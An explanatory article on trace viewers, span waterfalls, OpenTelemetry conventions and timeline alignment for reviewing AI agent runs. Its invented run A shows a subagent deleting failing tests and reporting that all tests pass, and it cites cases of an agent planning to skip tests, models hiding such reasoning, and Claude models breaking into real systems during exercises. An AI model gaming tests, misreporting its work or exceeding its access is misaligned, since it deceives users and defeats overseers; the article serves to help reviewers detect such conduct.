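# Event-Sequence Visualization and Trace Viewers for Reviewing AI Agent Runs

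## What an agent run leaves behind and what a reviewer must find in it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It runs commands, reads and edits files, searches the web or sends messages, and after each result it chooses the next step. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final answer. Every run leaves a record, often a very long one, which people read to judge the work, debug the agent or find out how something went wrong. Programs that display these records are called trace viewers.

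Most of the visualizations in these viewers predate AI agents. Hospitals, shops and websites have stored sequences of events for decades. *A Survey of Approaches for Event Sequence Analysis and Visualization* (Yeshchenko and Mendling, 2022) traces the methods for drawing these sequences to two fields, information visualization and process mining, which developed with hardly any exchange of ideas. The survey's running example is the treatment of sepsis patients, with events such as registration, triage, blood tests and discharge. An agent run is also a sequence of events, but with far more text attached to each step.

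### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. The agent program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until a response contains no tool request. A model call is one query and its response, and a tool call is one execution of a tool.

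The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, includes a short example of an agent asked to fix the failing tests for one source file. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source and test files, edits the source file, reruns the tests, and ends by reporting that all three now pass.

The prompt grows with every pass through the loop, because each new prompt contains the old one plus the latest output. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so both companies' agents compact long conversations by replacing older messages with a shorter stand-in. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process. A reviewer therefore has reason to look for compactions, because the stored record can still show an early instruction that the model no longer has.

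A lead agent can also delegate part of its task to a subagent, a second agent with its own loop and prompt. In Anthropic's toolkit, the subagent returns only its final response. This saves space in the lead agent's prompt, but the lead agent doesn't receive the steps that led to the response.

### Events, sequences and traces

An event is one recorded occurrence with a type and a time. A point event, such as a message from a human operator or a compaction, has a single time. An interval event has a start and an end, like a test suite that runs for half a minute. The events of one record, in time order, form an event sequence. Yeshchenko and Mendling classify sequences by how much information each event carries. A list of types alone (read, edit, test) is enough to find recurring patterns, but answering questions about duration requires timestamps. Agent records usually hold both, along with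 text and numbers.

A trace is the stored record of one run, though sources differ on how much it covers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for the complete record of one attempt at a task. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the guide to the company's dashboard for agent records, uses "trace" for the record of a single turn, which is the work that follows one user message. A session can hold several turns.

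For each step (called a "span" in tracing software), the OpenAI dashboard shows the recorded input, output, duration and status. One example in the guide lasts 1 minute 37 seconds and contains a lead agent, two subagents, 11 model calls and 10 tool calls. The two subagents worked at the same time, so even this short record is more than a simple list. The record can also have missing data. A blank token count means the number is unknown, but a hasty reader could take it for zero.

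The number of events in a trace depends partly on the logging software. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who opted in to logging, contains 2 million tool calls but 11.6 million logged events, because the logs also store tool outputs, progress updates and reasoning text. Tool calls are therefore a safer unit than events for comparing trace lengths. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 runs of coding agents on public GitHub projects, up to 29 September 2026, and counted an average of 45.6 tool calls per run. *TraceLab* (2026) reports about 11 per user request for developers' local coding agents. The difference may arise because a developer at the keyboard can split a job into smaller requests.

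Evaluations can run much longer. In their paper on *Transect*, a transcript-analysis package from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examine one run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning research paper. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 subagents, and a human operator sent 57 messages. The whole run generated about 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and subagents accounted for 89% of the tokens. Reading that much text at ordinary speed would take several hundred hours.

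### Runs A and B

Run A is an invented example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A user asks a lead agent to make a project's failing tests pass. The lead agent runs the tests, hands the repair to a subagent and reports success after 180 seconds.

| Seconds | Agent | Event | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Lead | Model call | Requests a test run | Success |
| 10–40 | Lead | Run tests | 40 tests, 3 fail | Error |
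| 40–50 | Lead | Model call | Delegates the repair | Success |
| 50–150 | Lead | Subagent works | Returns its final message | Success |
| 50–65 | Subagent | Model call | Requests the source file | Success |
| 65–66 | Subagent | Read source file | File contents | Success |
| 66–85 | Subagent | Model call | Requests an edit | Success |
| 85–86 | Subagent | Edit test file | Deletes the three failing tests | Success |
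| 86–95 | Subagent | Model call | Requests a test run | Success |
| 95–125 | Subagent | Run tests | 37 tests, all pass | Success |
| 125–150 | Subagent | Model call | Reports "all tests pass" | Success |
| 150–180 | Lead | Model call | Reports success to the user | Success |

The faulty step is the edit at 85–86. It takes one second out of 180, and its status is "success" because the status records only whether the tool changed the file. The only event with an error status is the first test run, which worked correctly and found three real failures. The lead agent receives only the subagent's closing message, which is true of the 37 tests that remain.

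Real agents have come close to this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests. In run A, a reviewer would look for such a plan in the model call at 66–85, just before the edit, but cannot count on finding one there. Ezell and colleagues add that penalizing a model in training for reasoning about such tricks can lead it to hide them.

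Run B is identical to run A except that the edit at 85–86 repairs the source file, after which all 40 tests pass. The event types, times, statuses and closing reports all match. A reviewer can tell the runs apart only by noticing which file the edit changed, or that the second test run included 37 tests in run A and 40 in run B.

### Seven review tasks

People open a trace with different questions, and the question largely decides which drawing is useful.

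1. Check one result. This usually falls to the user who gave the agent the task. On GitHub the user gets a pull request, a proposed change to the code with a description. As Richards and colleagues point out, the pull request does not show which files the agent read or whether it ran the tests. Anthropic separates the record from the outcome with the case of a flight-booking agent: the agent may announce a booking at the end, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Few users check thoroughly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb.

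2. Find the faulty step. Developers do this when an agent fails, and evaluators, who measure what agents can do, when a score looks wrong. Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, list typical questions about coding agents: whether the agent located the bug before editing, whether it kept exploring the same files, whether it tested its fix properly. The fault may also lie outside the agent. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. After the evaluators repaired faulty grading and unclear tasks, and loosened the software around the model, it scored 95%.

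3. Reconstruct an incident. After an agent has caused harm, an investigator has to establish what happened in what order, and why. Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that an incident report should describe the whole trajectory, and that someone must save the agent's input early, because manipulated input may exist only briefly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises that were meant to be offline. The runs involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The company's first account, in July, had accepted the models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation; the later one withdrew that reading as too trusting of what the models wrote. Anthropic had also conceded in July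 that it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

4. See what changed. A coding agent's main product is often the code that it writes or edits, as Bolin notes, and its closing message may describe that product badly. A user wants to know which files are different now. An investigator also wants the action behind each difference and the inputs behind the action. In run A this question leads straight to the test file.

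5. Follow several agents. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, built an interface for researchers and developers who supervise whole fleets of agents at once. Evaluators meet the same problem inside a single run. In the research-paper run, Pilditch and colleagues found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written. Opening a file does not prove that the second agent used what it found there.

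6. Compare runs. A developer who has changed a prompt or swapped the model compares runs from before and after, and an evaluator sets successful runs beside failed ones. Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next even when nobody has changed anything, so a difference between two single runs may be chance. A single run settles still less. The lead agent in the research-paper run seemed to spend very little effort on forming hypotheses, and Pilditch and colleagues could not tell whether it preferred other work, whether its software supported scientific work badly, or whether the reasoning never reached the transcript.

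7. Survey many runs. This is mostly evaluators' work. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises, many with transcripts as long as a novel. Pass rates alone had hidden the reasons for failure: one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Incident investigators survey too, on a scale that rules out reading. To look for further break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged.

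*A Multi-Level Task Framework for Event Sequence Analysis* (Zinat, Sakhamuri and colleagues, 2024) derives six analysis goals from 58 papers: anomaly detection, stage progression, pattern exploration, prediction and recommendation, correlation and causality, and cohort comparison. Finding a faulty step, comparing runs and surveying many runs fit these goals well, but checking one result and seeing what changed do not, perhaps because analysts of patient histories or web clicks seldom have to audit a single record against the files it left behind. Tools borrowed from event-sequence research are likely to be weakest at those last two tasks.

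### What a drawing adds and what it omits

A reader of plain text has to go line by line and remember the earlier lines, and a drawing reduces some of that effort. Placing events along a shared time axis shows their order and overlap, so the reader doesn't have to compare timestamps. Drawing each step's duration as length makes slow steps stand out. Color lets the reader find all events of one type at once, as long as there are few enough types to have clearly different colors. Jyu and colleagues' viewer draws a coding agent's run as a graph, and the five people who tried it singled out its colors for phases of work as useful.

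A mark on a chart can show perhaps four or five properties of an event, so reviewers have to click to see the command, the edited lines and the model's reasoning. Designers also choose which properties to keep. The timeline in *Transect* places events by the order of the lead agent's outputs, so equal distances on it can represent very different amounts of time, as Pilditch and colleagues state. A chart can't show what the software didn't log, and Pilditch and colleagues' record of shared files misses some shell commands and direct messages between agents. The length of a mark shows how long an event took, which is a poor guide to its importance. On a chart 900 pixels wide, each test run in run A fills 150 pixels and the deletion of the three tests fills 5. If the chart shows only type, time and status, run B looks exactly the same as run A.

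## Recording a run as spans and reading the waterfall view

Many trace viewers show an agent run as a waterfall. Each step gets its own row, with a bar showing when it ran and indentation showing which step started it. Engineers first used these displays to find out why large web services were slow, and the makers of agent tools adopted them with few changes.

### Distributed tracing

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built for this purpose. Its main example is a web search, in which a front-end server passes the query to hundreds of other servers, which each search part of the index. Other services check the spelling or look for advertisements, images and news. One search could involve thousands of machines. If it was slow, an engineer could see the total time but not which service was responsible.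 The cause was hard to find because services changed from week to week, a different team maintained each one, and many requests shared the same machines.

Separate logs from each machine would not have solved this, because someone would still have had to work out which entries belonged to the same search. Some earlier systems inferred the connections statistically, which takes a lot of data and is imprecise. Dapper attaches identifiers to the work instead. Its basic record is the span, a piece of work with a start and an end. Most spans at Google were calls from one program to another. A span contains:

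- a trace ID, which all spans of one request share
- its own span ID
- a parent ID, the span ID of the work that caused it (the first span, called the root, has none)
- a name and the start and end times
- optional annotations, which are notes that developers add, such as the name of a database table

A program rebuilds a request as a tree by collecting all spans with the same trace ID and attaching each one to its parent.

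Dapper keeps the current trace ID and span ID in a small record called the trace context. When a program calls another machine, it sends the context with the call, so any further calls that machine makes get the right parent span. If a program postpones some work, it stores the context with the postponed task. Google put this into a few libraries that nearly all its programs already used, so most developers didn't have to change their code. Out of thousands of applications, 73 needed some manual work to pass the context on.

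Tracing every request in a Google web search cluster raised average response time by 16.3%. Tracing one request in 16 raised it by 2.1%, which was within the measurement error. The first production version of Dapper therefore recorded about one request in 1,024. Sigelman and colleagues argue that this is enough for busy services, because any notable pattern will turn up thousands of times. For quieter services, they were introducing a scheme that aims for a fixed number of traces per unit of time, so services with less traffic record a larger share of their requests.

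Google sampled a second time before storing spans. It converted each trace ID into a number between 0 and 1 and kept a span only if the number was below a threshold. All spans in a trace got the same number, so the trace was kept or discarded as a whole, even if its spans came from thousands of machines.

### How to draw and read a waterfall

The viewer puts the root span in the first row and lists each span's children below it, indented one level and usually sorted by start time. The time axis covers the whole trace. If the chart is *W* pixels wide and the trace lasts *T* seconds, a span that starts *s* seconds into the trace and lasts *d* seconds gets a bar that begins at *Ws/T* and is *Wd/T* pixels wide. For run A on a 900-pixel chart, the scale is 5 pixels per second.

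Run A becomes 13 spans, one for each of the 12 steps listed earlier and a root span for the lead agent. In the sketch below, each character stands for five seconds, `x` marks an error status, and `|` marks a one-second step, which would be too narrow to draw to scale.

```
Seconds                   0         50        100       150   180
Lead agent                ====================================
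  Model call              ==
  Run tests (error)         xxxxxx
  Model call                      ==
  Subagent                          ====================
    Model call                      ===
    Read source file                   |
    Model call                         ====
    Edit test file                         |
    Model call                             ==
    Run tests                                ======
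    Model call                                     =====
  Model call                                            ======
```

The indentation shows that the subagent made the edit and that the lead agent started the subagent. A child span can still finish after its parent. Sigelman and colleagues found many programs at Google that returned an answer while some of the work they had started was still running. An agent that leaves a command running in the background would likewise produce a child bar that extends past the end of its parent's.

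A gap is a stretch where the parent's bar continues but none of its children is running. The parent may have been computing or waiting, or the software may have failed to record a step. All three look the same on the chart. Run A has no gaps.

Bars that overlap in time show parallel work. Suppose the lead agent in run A had also started a second subagent at second 50 to update the documentation, and this subagent finished at second 120. The lead agent can't write its final report until both subagents are done, so the run still takes 180 seconds. The chain of steps that determines the total time is the critical path. To find it, a reader starts at the final step, finds the step it had to wait for, and repeats this back to the beginning. Here the path goes through the repair subagent, which finishes at second 150, so speeding up the documentation subagent wouldn't shorten the run. Speeding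 up the repair subagent would shorten it by up to 30 seconds, after which the report would have to wait for the documentation subagent.

Dapper was good at answering this sort of question. A Google engineer wrote a program to extract critical paths from web search traces, and found network trouble on the critical path of most slow searches. According to Sigelman and colleagues, even the most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about such causes.

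In run A as defined, nothing runs in parallel, so every model call and tool call is on the critical path. The model calls take 118 seconds and the tool calls take 62. Someone trying to make the agent faster would look at the two test runs, which together take a minute, or the 30-second final report before the one-second edit.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

In this format, an agent run becomes a trace, each model call and tool call becomes a span, and a subagent becomes a branch of the tree. Viewers can read traces from many different agents only if the agents' software uses the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring data, publishes lists of such names, called semantic conventions.

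Two OpenTelemetry documents cover most of an agent run. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model and tool calls, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. The named pieces of data on a span are called attributes. Many are optional, and software stores some of them only if the user turns them on.

| Span | What it covers | Main attributes | Stored only if switched on |
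|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One invocation of an agent | Agent's name and ID, conversation ID, model, token counts | Instructions, messages to and from the agent |
| `chat` and similar | One model call | Provider, model requested, model that responded, token counts, reason the model stopped | Instructions, messages to and from the model, list of available tools |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name and type, call ID | Arguments, result |

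There is also a `create_agent` span, mainly for agents that run on a remote service. If an operation ends in an error, its span can include the error type, such as a timeout.

Run A's edit would be a span named `execute_tool` followed by the name of the editing tool. The tool's arguments would include the file path and the new text, but the software does not store them by default. OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, messages and tool data because they often contain sensitive information and can be very large. Developers can choose to store this data on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing environments, or keep it in a separate store with its own access rules and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for production systems where volume or privacy is a concern.

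Google made a similar choice for Dapper, which stored the names of calls but not their contents. Its spans averaged 426 bytes. Agent spans with full text are far larger, partly because the conventions define a model call's input as the chat history sent to the model. That history grows with every pass through the agent loop. If each pass adds one unit of text, the prompts of *n* model calls contain *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units, so a run of 100 calls stores 5,050 units of text for a conversation that is 100 units long.

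The repetition is still useful because each model-call span shows what the model received at that moment. A reviewer can compare two successive inputs and see whether a compaction removed an early instruction.

The conventions are unfinished, and both documents label them "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice at their old address, directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* dates the move to June 2026. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) found no official release in the new repository as of 21 August.

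Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` (Greptime, 2026). OpenTelemetry asks existing software to keep using the old names unless the user chooses the new ones. Two programs can therefore store the same fact under different names, and a search for the new name will miss spans that use the old one.

Support among coding agents is uneven too. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists VS Code Copilot as exporting traces, and Codex as exporting log events and metrics. Claude Code also exports log events and metrics, and its trace export is in beta. Drawing a waterfall from Codex's export would first require building spans from its log events. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic also began a public beta of trace export in October 2026 for developers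 who build on its models.

### What viewers show beside the waterfall

In a typical Dapper session, an engineer chose a service and a time period, compared groups of similar requests in a table, looked at a histogram of their response times, and only then opened a single trace in the waterfall view.

Viewers for agents keep much of this order. OpenSearch's *Agent Traces*, the documentation for an add-on to the OpenSearch search and analytics software, describes a table of runs with the time, name, status, duration and token count of each, next to shortened versions of the input and output. Totals and the median duration appear above the table. When the user opens a run, one panel has tabs for a tree of spans, a graph of their dependencies, a timeline and the related logs. The tree shows nesting and the timeline shows duration, so the reader has to switch tabs to see what a waterfall shows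 at once. A second panel shows the selected span's details, including its messages, attributes and raw record.

The Aspire Dashboard, a free viewer that OpenTelemetry uses in its walkthrough, also shows a tree of spans with their attributes. Its main addition is that it can lay out stored messages as a conversation, with the instructions, user messages, model responses and tool calls in order. Many other viewers show these messages as raw data full of brackets and field names. For checking run A, the conversation layout is probably more useful than another chart, because the reviewer needs to read what the subagent asked the editing tool to do. Honeycomb also shows a selected span's messages, beside a timeline that groups spans by agent.

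The commercial platforms also differ in how they name steps. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) lists chains, model calls, tools and retrievers in LangSmith traces, and agents, generations, tools and spans in Langfuse traces. A Langfuse generation is roughly a LangSmith model call. Huang and colleagues object that LangSmith, Langfuse and Arize Phoenix display traces but don't give reviewers a structured way to record a judgment about each step.

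Annotrace converts six trace formats into a nested list of steps, and the reviewer answers questions about each step, such as whether it was correct. The user's question and the agent's final answer stay visible beside the steps as they scroll, which makes it easier to judge each step against the task. The length and color of a bar in the waterfall view don't help with that. Annotrace can also ask a language model to answer the same questions before the reviewer does. Two models that labeled the same six runs agreed on 91% of 22 answers, but this was a very small test, and agreement between models doesn't show that either was right.

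### Why the faulty edit in run A has no mark

In a waterfall view of run A, the faulty edit appears as a 5-pixel bar in the ordinary tool-call color, and the only red bar is the first test run. Test programs normally exit with an error code when a test fails, and software that records tool calls can easily treat that code as a failed call, even though the program ran correctly.

The controls for finding errors also lead to the first test run. OpenSearch's tree has a button that jumps to the next span with an error, and in run A it would stop only there. A filter that shows only failures would hide the edit. Honeycomb advises developers to copy the error status of a failed tool call to its parent span. In run A the parent is the lead agent, so its bar, which runs the full width of the chart, would turn red, while the subagent that deleted the tests would keep its normal color.

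A span's status records whether an operation finished without an error. For a web service, engineers often want to know this and how long the operation took, though Sigelman and colleagues report that Dapper was generally more useful for performance problems than for finding faults. The status is even less informative for language models because, as Imoh (2026) points out in *What Is AI Observability?*, an AI feature can produce wrong answers while every service it depends on reports success. In run A, the editing tool did exactly what the subagent requested, but the request was wrong. A reviewer can recognize this only by comparing the edit with what the user wanted.

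Huang and colleagues give an example from a set of trivia questions that require several searches. A coordinating agent asked a worker for notable American character actors and got Charlie Chaplin after four rounds of searching, then asked again and got Marlon Brando after four more. It then tried a different approach and found the right man, Bill McCutcheon. When it asked another worker to confirm that McCutcheon was an actor, the worker described him as a software engineer in its reasoning but answered "yes". The final answer was correct, so a simple check of the outcome would pass the run. A waterfall might show the eight wasted rounds as extra rows. The contradiction is harder to see because the worker's reasoning and answer are in the same round. In some traces, even the rounds don't have their own rows, because all of a worker's reasoning and searches are in one text field, which Annotrace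 has to split up.

A waterfall can show some errors of meaning if the people who set up the tracing know what to look for. Google's team for reviewing advertisements used Dapper to find database queries that went to the main copy when a read-only copy would have done and used fewer resources. The queries all succeeded, but the team could spot them because it had a clear rule about which copy to use and the traces recorded which one each query had reached. Similarly, the tracing for run A could store the path of every edited file, and the viewer could give edits to test files their own color. The 5-pixel bar would then stand out, but so would every legitimate change to a test, and a user who asked for new tests would see that color all over the chart.

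Without such a rule, a waterfall works best as an index to the text. Run A has four tool calls, not counting the one that starts the subagent, and only one of them changes a file. A reviewer who searches the tree for edits can find that call at once and open it to read the change. This takes longer in a real run, but it works better than starting with the longest bar or the red one.

### Gaps in the record

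So far run A's record has been complete. Often it would not be, and the chart gives little warning.

Missing spans are common partly because agent developers use many different frameworks, whereas Dapper could rely on a few libraries shared across Google. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), engineers have to find the right places in each framework to record data, translate its operations into the conventions, test the result and keep it up to date. The project is testing whether AI agents can do much of this work. Tool calls are especially likely to go unrecorded. OpenTelemetry notes that the application's own code often runs tools directly, and it encourages developers to add spans by hand for any calls the automatic recording misses.

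Some companies record at a gateway, a program that all their model calls pass through. Wang warns that a gateway alone can't provide a complete trace of an agent, because tools that run locally never go through it. In run A, the gateway would record seven model calls but not the edit that deleted the tests, which would appear only as a 5-pixel gap between two bars. The reviewer could find the subagent's request for the edit in the model's response just before the gap, but only if the gateway had stored the text.

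A broken parent link separates work from its cause. Suppose run A's subagent runs in another process and the trace context doesn't reach it. The subagent's spans then get a new trace ID, which splits the run into two traces. The lead agent's trace shows a 100-second call with nothing beneath it, and the faulty edit is in the other trace, which looks like a separate run. The opposite error is also possible, and Sigelman and colleagues mention cases in which Dapper linked unrelated events.

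A run can be missing from a viewer's list even when its span tree is intact. OpenSearch's table normally lists traces whose root span is an agent or model operation. If a web server receives the user's request and then starts the agent, the root is the web request and the agent is one level down. The run is then in the database but missing from the table unless the agent's span is marked. Newer versions of OpenSearch's data-processing software add this mark.

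Sampling is a much worse fit for reviewing agents than for finding slow services. It relies on a pattern recurring thousands of times, which doesn't help a reviewer with a question about one run. At Dapper's original rate of one in 1,024, the 6,390 attempts in the AI Security Institute's study of hacking exercises would leave about six traces, and someone investigating one harmful run would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding it in the store. Sigelman and colleagues say that services with only dozens of requests per second can trace every request without too much overhead, and most agents get far less use than that.

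A sampling rule that decides at the start of a run whether to keep it can't favor runs that later go wrong. The attributes that OpenTelemetry recommends making available for sampling decisions when a span begins include the operation, the provider and the model, none of which reveals how the run will end. Sampling also makes a broken parent link worse. If the lead agent and the subagent have separate trace IDs and the system keeps one trace in ten, it will keep both halves of run A only one time in a hundred.

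Missing text matters most in run A. Run A differs from run B in the edited file and the number of tests, and these details appear in the arguments and results of tool calls. The default settings leave out those arguments and results, so the two records are the same apart from small differences such as token counts, and a reviewer can't tell the runs apart in any viewer.

Even with text recording switched on, some of the text may be missing or unavailable to a reviewer. The conventions define a tool's result as what it returned if the execution succeeded, so software that follows the definition literally could drop the output of the first test run, because its status is an error. That span would then lack the figure of 40 tests, although the figure should still appear in the input of the next model call. Software may also shorten long messages, most likely by cutting the end, where test programs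 usually print their totals. If the text is stored separately, a reviewer may be able to open the chart but lack permission to read the text.

Very long runs are hard to fit on a waterfall chart, both in width and in height. The longest of the four break-ins that Anthropic reported took about 34 hours. On a 900-pixel chart, one pixel would cover 136 seconds, and all of run A would fit into less than two pixels. The lead agent in Pilditch and colleagues' research-paper run made 554 tool calls. At 20 pixels per row, these would take up about 11,000 pixels, or eleven screens, not counting model calls or the work of the 79 subagents. The sample query in OpenSearch's documentation for fetching all the spans of a trace returns at most 1,000.

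The usual remedy is to collapse branches of the tree and zoom in on part of the time axis. Zooming makes the short bars visible again, but the reviewer first has to know which part of the run to enlarge. Collapsing can hide the fault completely. If a reviewer of run A collapses the subagent, its eight rows become a single 100-second bar with the status "success".

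## Laying events on a timeline and aligning runs at a shared event

A waterfall view gets taller with every step, but a timeline with one row per category stays the same height. All file edits go in one row and all test runs in another, so a longer run only makes the rows more crowded. Unlike a waterfall view, the timeline doesn't show which step started which.

### LifeLines: one history on one screen

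*LifeLines* (Plaisant, Milash and colleagues, 1996) describes a timeline display designed for the Maryland Department of Juvenile Justice, where about 600 employees handled more than 50,000 cases a year. To understand one young person's history, staff had to type codes to call up dozens of text screens and search through them.

LifeLines puts the whole history on one screen, with time running from left to right. Bands with alternating background colors separate the categories: court cases, placements in institutions, assigned case workers and reviews. Cases appear as lines because they last for a while, while reviews appear as icons because they have only a date. The thickness of a case line shows how serious the alleged offense is, and the line gets darker as the case moves through the system. In the example record, a new charge of attempted murder appears as a thick but pale line because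 the case has not progressed yet. Clicking an item opens its details or highlights related items in other bands, such as the case that led to a placement.

Long records don't fit on a screen with all their labels. For the first view, Plaisant and colleagues' program drops the labels and squeezes the lines together into a silhouette of the record. They decided against scroll bars because people forget to scroll or don't realize that part of the picture is hidden. From this view, the reader can expand one band, collapse the others or stretch the time axis around a period of interest.

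About 60 of the department's staff saw the prototype and tried it on records based on real ones. The timelines exposed mistakes that were hard to spot in tables of dates, such as a case that someone had forgotten to close. Most staff were enthusiastic, but a few worried that color and thickness could bias the reader, and a thick line does make an incorrect entry look as alarming as a correct one.

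In *Viewing personal history records*, Alonso, Rose and colleagues (1998) gave 36 people either a table or a static LifeLines display and asked them questions about personal histories. The LifeLines group answered much faster overall, mainly on questions that involved comparing time spans or connecting categories, and remembered more afterwards. The static display handled exact dates and overlapping items poorly, so Alonso and colleagues proposed adding interactive features.

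Run A looks like this with one row per category. Each character again stands for five seconds, and `|` marks a one-second step.

```
Seconds       0         50        100       150   180
Model calls   ==      ===========      ===========
Test runs       ======           ======
File reads                 |
File edits                     |
```

The deletion of the tests is now the only mark in its row, so a reviewer checking when the agent changed files can find it immediately. The row of model calls is less helpful because the lead agent's call at 40–50 and the subagent's call at 50–65 merge into one bar, which doesn't show that a different agent has taken over. The problem would be worse if two subagents worked at once, because their calls would overlap in the same row. Separate rows for each agent would solve this but make the chart taller again.

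### Aligning many histories

LifeLines shows one record at a time. Its successor, LifeLines2, stacks many records vertically and draws their events as colored triangles. Wang, Plaisant and colleagues developed it with medical researchers who wanted to know, for example, whether patients' asthma attacks tend to come before or after their first pneumonia (*Aligning Temporal Data by Sentinel Events*, 2008). On a calendar axis, one patient's pneumonia may be years away from another's, so the researcher has to zoom in on each patient in turn and remember what the previous ones looked like.

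LifeLines2 has three operators. Align gives all records a common zero point, rank sorts them by how often an event type occurs, and filter removes records that have too few events of some type or lack a given sequence. Alignment works as follows:

1. The user chooses an event type as the sentinel event, such as pneumonia, and which occurrence to use. The default is the first.
2. The program removes every record that doesn't have that many occurrences.
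3. In each remaining record, it finds the time *t*₀ of the chosen occurrence and moves every event from its original time *t* to *t* − *t*₀.
4. The axis labels change from dates to distances such as "−1 month" and "+1 month", and the sentinel events line up vertically.

Zooming in around the zero point now enlarges the same part of every record. The University of Maryland's *Lifelines2* web page includes an example with 377 patients who received a contrast agent for an X-ray or similar scan. In a small share of patients, such agents reduce kidney function, which raises blood creatinine. The user aligns the records at the first dose, ranks them by the number of high creatinine readings, and looks for high readings in the two weeks after that dose.

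### The 2008 experiment

Wang and colleagues tested how much alignment helps. Medical professionals were hard to recruit, so the 20 participants were graduate students, faculty and staff. They worked with invented records of student careers, with events such as paper submissions, dissertation proposals and defenses. Each person did four tasks twice, once with the align, rank and filter operators and once with only rank and filter. The order varied between participants, and the two versions used different data of similar difficulty.

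| Task | Time with alignment | Errors with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count students who submitted a paper within a month after their proposal (5 records) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2. The same question (20 records) | 65% faster | Fewer and smaller |
| 3. Count students with at least three papers between proposal and defense | No real difference (2.9%) | Somewhat fewer, weak evidence |
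| 4. Find the most common event within a month of a student's first paper | 62% faster | No significant difference |

Wang and colleagues report a 61% gain from alignment on complex tasks. In task 1, all five records fit on the screen, so participants could answer without zooming or scrolling and alignment had little to add. Task 3 asked about the period between two events, and alignment fixes the position of only one of them. The most effective approach was to align on the defense alone, since every student who defends must already have made a proposal. Nobody tried this, and most participants with access to alignment aligned on the proposal. They had only 15 minutes of training, and choosing a good sentinel event may take more practice.

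The timer started only after participants had read the task and planned their approach, so the percentages leave out the time spent deciding where to align. That time could be long for someone reviewing an unfamiliar batch of agent runs.

A second part of the experiment tested intervals of validity, which are thin lines that extend from a point event to show how long the fact it records probably holds. For example, a diagnosis of rheumatism has one date in the record, but the condition lasts for years. In two further tasks, participants had to find overlapping events with and without the lines. The lines made no difference to speed. Participants made more errors with them on the easier task and fewer on the harder one, though the evidence for the second effect was weak. One participant said she relied on the picture when the lines were visible and was less inclined to zoom in and check. When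 four medical professionals tried the program, two mistook the lines for known durations. The University of Maryland mentions this confusion in explaining why only early versions had the feature.

Some facts in an agent run also hold only for a limited time. A test result holds until someone changes the code, so a viewer could draw a line from each test result to the next file edit. This interval is more certain than a guessed one for rheumatism, because the trace normally contains the edit that ends it. It can still be wrong if another program changes the files without leaving an event in the trace. In run A, the line for "all tests pass" would run from second 125 to the end and look reassuring, although three tests are missing.

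### Two agent runs aligned at the first failing test

In run A, the first failing test result arrives at second 40. Run C is another invented attempt at the same task. Its single agent reads the source file at second 20 and the test file at second 50, then runs the tests and gets its first failing result at second 95. After one long model call, the agent repairs the source file at second 140, reruns the tests and finishes at second 235.

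In the sketch below, `R` is a file read, `T` a test run, `F` the arrival of the first failing result and `E` an edit. Dots are mostly model calls.

```
Clock time
Run A  ..TTTTTTF....R...E.TTTTTT...........
Run C  ....R.....R..TTTTTTF........E.TTTTTT...........

Aligned at the first failing result
Run A             ..TTTTTTF....R...E.TTTTTT...........
Run C  ....R.....R..TTTTTTF........E.TTTTTT...........
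Zero                      ^
```

On clock time, run C seems to lag behind run A throughout. Aligning the runs at the test failure puts both edits at +45 seconds (85 − 40 for run A and 140 − 95 for run C). The second test runs and the final reports also line up, so the whole 55-second difference comes from before the failure. Run C reads two files in that period, while run A reads none and opens the source file only after the tests fail.

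This raises the question of whether agents that read the code before testing tend to repair it, while those that start with the tests tend to tamper with them. Answering it would take a larger batch than two runs. As with run B, the reviewer also has to open the edits to see which one is the repair.

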